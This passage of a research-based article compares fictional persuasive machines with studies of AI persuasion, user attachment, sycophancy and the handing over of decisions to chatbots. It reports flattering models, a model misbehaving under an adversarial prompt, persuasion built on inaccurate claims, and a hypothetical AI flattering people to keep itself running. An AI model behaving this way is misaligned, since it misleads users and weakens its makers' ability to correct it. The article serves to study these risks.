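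The model copied more from characters who resembled the polite assistant its makers had trained it to be. In another experiment, when somebody told the characters not to do something, the helpful ones began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. After training, the model was more likely to bring up bees.

This could make the persuasive machines a worse influence than the killers. Skynet has little in common with a chatbot, but a humanoid that offers to do the housework has a good deal, and so does Tilly with its smoothie coupon. Nobody has yet tested these characters, and training a model on a few thousand very short stories at the end is quite different from including a shelf of novels among billions of other pages. Still, *Story Imprinting* similarly concludes that bad behaviour may have more influence when the character resembles the assistant.

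Researchers disagree about how long any of these effects last. *Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2* described the results of an early experiment by the group behind Tice's study as only "mildly positive". OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* accepts that stories of humans losing control to AI could shape how an AI expects to behave. In September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reviewed the studies so far and found that the benefit of good examples survived later training in some, but in others it faded as the model learned to reason at length, or weakened when someone pressured the model to misbehave.

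### Models that know the plots and choose differently

Today's models can recall the stories, but when asked what to do, their answers seldom match what the fictional machines did. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall key decisions by robots and AI in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to invent alternatives to each. People then voted on which choices they would want a machine to make. The fictional machines' decisions matched those preferences 21.2 per cent of the time. A current model's choices matched them 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent when it was also given written rules derived from the stories.

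In one question, the machine can turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Human voters and the model with the rules both preferred that it stop and ask its makers. They also rejected Skynet's fictional choice to launch the missiles.

The comparison makes the models look better than they are. Writers need conflict, so they have machines make bad decisions, while the model picked from a list that included several plainly decent options. The final scores are based on only 51 questions on which the voters agreed. The model also relied on memory for the plots and got some wrong. For example, it said Skynet attacks to save the planet, when in the film it attacks to save itself. As the blackmail tests showed, choosing the right answer in a quiz isn't the same as acting well with access to an office email account.

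Sermanet and colleagues also tested the model with a prompt designed to make it misbehave. Without the rules, it agreed with people only 23.3 per cent of the time, almost the same as the fictional machines. Adding the rules brought agreement back up to 92.3 per cent. A model can apparently know how Skynet behaves without imitating it until someone prompts it to. The results are therefore compatible with the worry about training data, but they count against the idea that knowing the stories is enough to turn a model bad.

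Long before Tice's experiment, someone on the forum where the fan fiction dispute took place had tried an informal version of it. In a mock-solemn comment clearly addressed to future language models, the writer declared that CelestAI was far more likely to come into existence than a paperclip machine. The writer added that any model that couldn't yet process video could read transcripts of *My Little Pony*, and in a revised version promised that people under CelestAI's care could stay human if they liked.

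Another user replied with a fake encyclopaedia entry claiming that ponies are better than humans, and the two argued about which doctrine was true. At a few hundred words, the comment was far too short to shape a model. Tice and colleagues added more than five billion tokens of good examples to get their result. One reader did thank the writer for finally getting them to read "Friendship Is Optimal".

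## Can real AI systems persuade people as the stories imagine?

CelestAI can talk almost anyone into almost anything, and the other persuasive machines have some of the same gift. It combines four abilities, and researchers have looked for each of them in real systems:

1. changing people's opinions
2. doing so better than a person could
3. keeping people attached for months
4. getting people to hand over their decisions

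The first two have the strongest evidence, partly because a researcher can test them in a single afternoon.

### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and then rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 political issues and included a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

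A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, moved people's opinions by nearly 12 points on average. Chatting with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the models persuasive.

| Change | Extra points of persuasion |
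|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (small and large open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The second model was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to learn which replies changed people's minds. This method made a small free model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. ELOPe improves emails in roughly the same way in *Avogadro Corp*.

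The last row of the table is evidence against most of the stories. In these experiments, knowing the person hardly made the AI more persuasive, whereas CelestAI studies each person's life to learn what they want most, and Tilly knows when Sai is craving something sweet. Filling the conversation with information helped far more. When told to use facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Subtler methods, such as appealing to the person's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as possible.

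Many of the extra facts were wrong. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the March 2025 GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, with 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of this approach, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. A machine designed only to win agreement would therefore gain no particular advantage from lying, or from checking its facts.

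A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Better than a champion debater

Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in an early study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). In it, 820 people debated online against another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents had personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 82 per cent higher than in debates between two people. That increase would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The version published in 2025 had 900 participants and almost the same main result, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).

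Salvi's result suggests that personal information matters a lot, but Hackenburg's suggests it matters very little. Each group in Salvi's experiment had only 150 debates, so the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 per cent. Hackenburg's experiments were far larger and tried three ways of using personal information, so they deserve more weight.

Salvi's human debaters were ordinary internet users. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, looked for stronger opponents. They ran a tournament to find naturally persuasive people and recruited professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers didn't tell the people on the other end whether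 they were talking to a human or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't clearly improve their results. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

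The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached group. People were also poor at noticing errors, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

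The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the final experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were no longer clearly more generous.

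A machine that talks to someone every day could keep renewing its effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monthly chat moves a woman's opinion by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives until the next chat. Her opinion would have moved 10 points after the first chat, 14 after the second, and eventually about 17. Even that shift is far from persuading somebody to give up her body, and the calculation assumes that the effects add up, which these experiments didn't test.

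The newest models in the experiments were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released stronger ones since. The figures show what AI could do by the spring of 2026 and shouldn't be taken as an upper limit.

### The chatbot people wanted back

The best-known case of attachment to a chatbot began with a faulty update to GPT-4o. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and it endorsed harmful statements. Within days OpenAI withdrew it, calling it "overly flattering or agreeable", and went back to an earlier version.

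That version was still friendly enough for people to miss it. OpenAI removed it when launching GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many paying customers objected that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. TechRadar quoted the company as acknowledging that some users preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth".

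This time OpenAI went ahead with removing GPT-4o, despite a campaign to save it that was by then called #keep4o. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described others who were trying to make replacements.

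The protesters were probably a small minority. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate the attachment, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so most people couldn't have chosen it. But some people complained because they had built their work around the model and wanted more time to change, not because they loved it. The episode shows that a chatbot can keep some people loyal for many months, but it doesn't show how many people.

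### Four weeks with a companion

Experiments can measure attachment more carefully, though over a shorter time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the inner workings of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

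At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Yet people grew sadder about conversations ending, and did so faster with the warm versions. At the end of the study, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, around twice the rate among people who had talked to it only once.

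About 23 per cent of participants came to like the AI less while missing it more, a pattern that can be an early sign of dependence. The researchers would expect one additional person to show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. A month with a warm version brought no measurable improvement in people's emotional or social health. People also found the warmest version less appealing than a moderately warm one, so a real Samantha might appeal more if she were a little less warm.

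*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how flattery from an AI affects people's other relationships. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either without an AI or discussing personal matters with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. By the end, those with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). But they spent about as much time with other people, so nothing like Vashti's isolation appeared in three weeks.

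In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. How close participants felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them or remembered earlier conversations.

Other results are less worrying. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. None of these trials asked people to use an AI for longer than four weeks, so the evidence that attachment lasts for months comes mainly from cases like GPT-4o, where users weren't randomly assigned and the most attached were the most vocal.

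### Handing over decisions

People do act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62 per cent did. Those who had discussed personal problems ended up no happier in the long run than a control group who had chatted about their hobbies.

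The 75 per cent is less striking given that 60 per cent of that control group also said they had followed the AI's advice. People can also take advice without handing over the decision. A man who asks a chatbot about his knee and then does the exercises it suggests may have thought the advice over first.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched real conversations for something closer to a handover. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to 1.5 million conversations that people had with its model Claude during one week in December 2025. They used AI to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

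| What the classifier found | How often |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as a crisis | about 1 in 300 conversations |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | about 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk was concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

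Some users asked Claude to write every message to a person they were dating and tell them when to send it, then came back for the next one. A few asked about almost everything they did, such as "should I shower or eat first". Others sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once because it didn't sound like them. In general, users asked for a verdict or a script, and Claude provided it. When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude had usually agreed too readily with what they already thought, and had rarely made things up.

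The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when people had apparently taken on moral judgements that weren't their own or acted against their values, and these conversations often contained signs of regret. A user's approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation did any harm.

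The risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say why. They saw only single conversations with one company's product, and usually couldn't tell what a user did afterwards. So the table is better evidence that these handovers happen than it is of exactly how often they happen.

Most people say they don't want to go that far. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. In their written answers, they were often happy to let it do much of the work if a person could check it, approve it or make the final decision. The finance chief in "A Friendly Face" has this arrangement, reading each email before she says "send".

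### How close is this to the stories?

The stories' best predictions are about flattery and dependence. A user who sends every message as Claude wrote it is starting to depend on Claude as the whispering earring's wearers came to depend on its advice, and GPT-4o's defenders missed it when it was withdrawn, much as Theodore missed Samantha when she left. The writers also understood that a machine could do much to persuade people without lying.

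The stories were less accurate about who leads the conversation. CelestAI and the humanoids have a goal and steer people towards it. The chatbots in Sharma's conversations mostly followed the user's lead, which is bad for someone who believes the neighbours are spying on him, but doesn't move a whole population towards one goal. When a chatbot did argue for a chosen position, researchers had told it to, and it persuaded people by producing facts faster than a person could, not by finding someone's secret weakness.

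The stories also give one machine abilities that these experiments tested separately. Hackenburg's AI persuaders were strangers to the participants, and Kirk's warm companions weren't trying to persuade anyone of anything. CelestAI spends months becoming David's friend before it asks for anything. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective, so an AI that had earned someone's affection might persuade them better than a stranger could. But people might feel betrayed if a trusted companion started campaigning.

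### Whose goal is it?

None of this evidence shows an AI persuading people in order to advance its own goals. OpenAI blamed the flattering update on its training methods. It had long used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to help train its models, but said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

That still resembles the beginning of one of these stories. OpenAI wanted a helpful assistant but partly rewarded approval, and people approve of flattery. What it rewarded differed from what it wanted, as with the manager who paid his staff for each call they closed. Stanford University (2026) describes an experiment in which people who got overly agreeable advice became surer that they were right and less empathetic, but still preferred the agreeable AI. However, OpenAI noticed the problem and removed the update in a few days, which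 nobody in "With Folded Hands" could do.

It is harder to say how far companies flatter people on purpose to keep them using a product. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the newer ones behaved more as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Commercial pressure would explain this, but so would training on short conversations, where warmth appeals most. OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o is hard to explain by the pursuit of engagement alone, since it upset the most devoted customers. Sharma and colleagues also examined a model that Anthropic trains to judge which replies are best. It neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies by much, so in that case the company was closer to neglecting the problem than to causing it on purpose.

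The harm to a person is the same whether it serves a company's aims or a machine's, but the remedies differ. Customers, courts and regulators can press a company to retrain its model. If a future AI flattered people to keep itself running, its makers would first have to discover this, and the people it had charmed might defend it. GPT-4o's users defended that model, though there is no sign that it asked them to.

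### Would rival machines or stubborn people weaken the effect?

If both sides in an election had equally persuasive AI, the effects might partly cancel out, since a voter might hear 30 claims for a policy in the morning and 30 against it in the afternoon. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI would then have great power, because they could decide which positions it argued for.

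Competition may make flattery worse. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Most of them chose it because they felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to, not for the quality of its advice. In Thompson's model of the zinc trade, people are safer if they can leave one machine for another, but these people would leave for the one that flatters them. Butler's professor expected machines to gain power this way, through the choices of satisfied customers.

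These were short conversations, though, like the humanoids' free trial. Over a month, Kirk's participants got tired of warmth and grew fonder of the colder versions, so some customers might eventually switch back.

People have other defences. They may not have the patience for a long political conversation unless they are paid to have it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to take an AI's moral advice when it gave bad reasons. But studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

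The most useful defence against AI persuasion may be finding out afterwards who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about physics, probability and logic, then let them discuss five of their answers with an AI. The AI always argued for the correct answer with some people and for a wrong answer with others. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion, and people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best.

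When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people soon grew wary, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded them only 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, it persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and they trusted it no less than the AI that was always right. Anyone can look up an answer in physics, but a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband will never find out what would have happened if she had ignored its advice.
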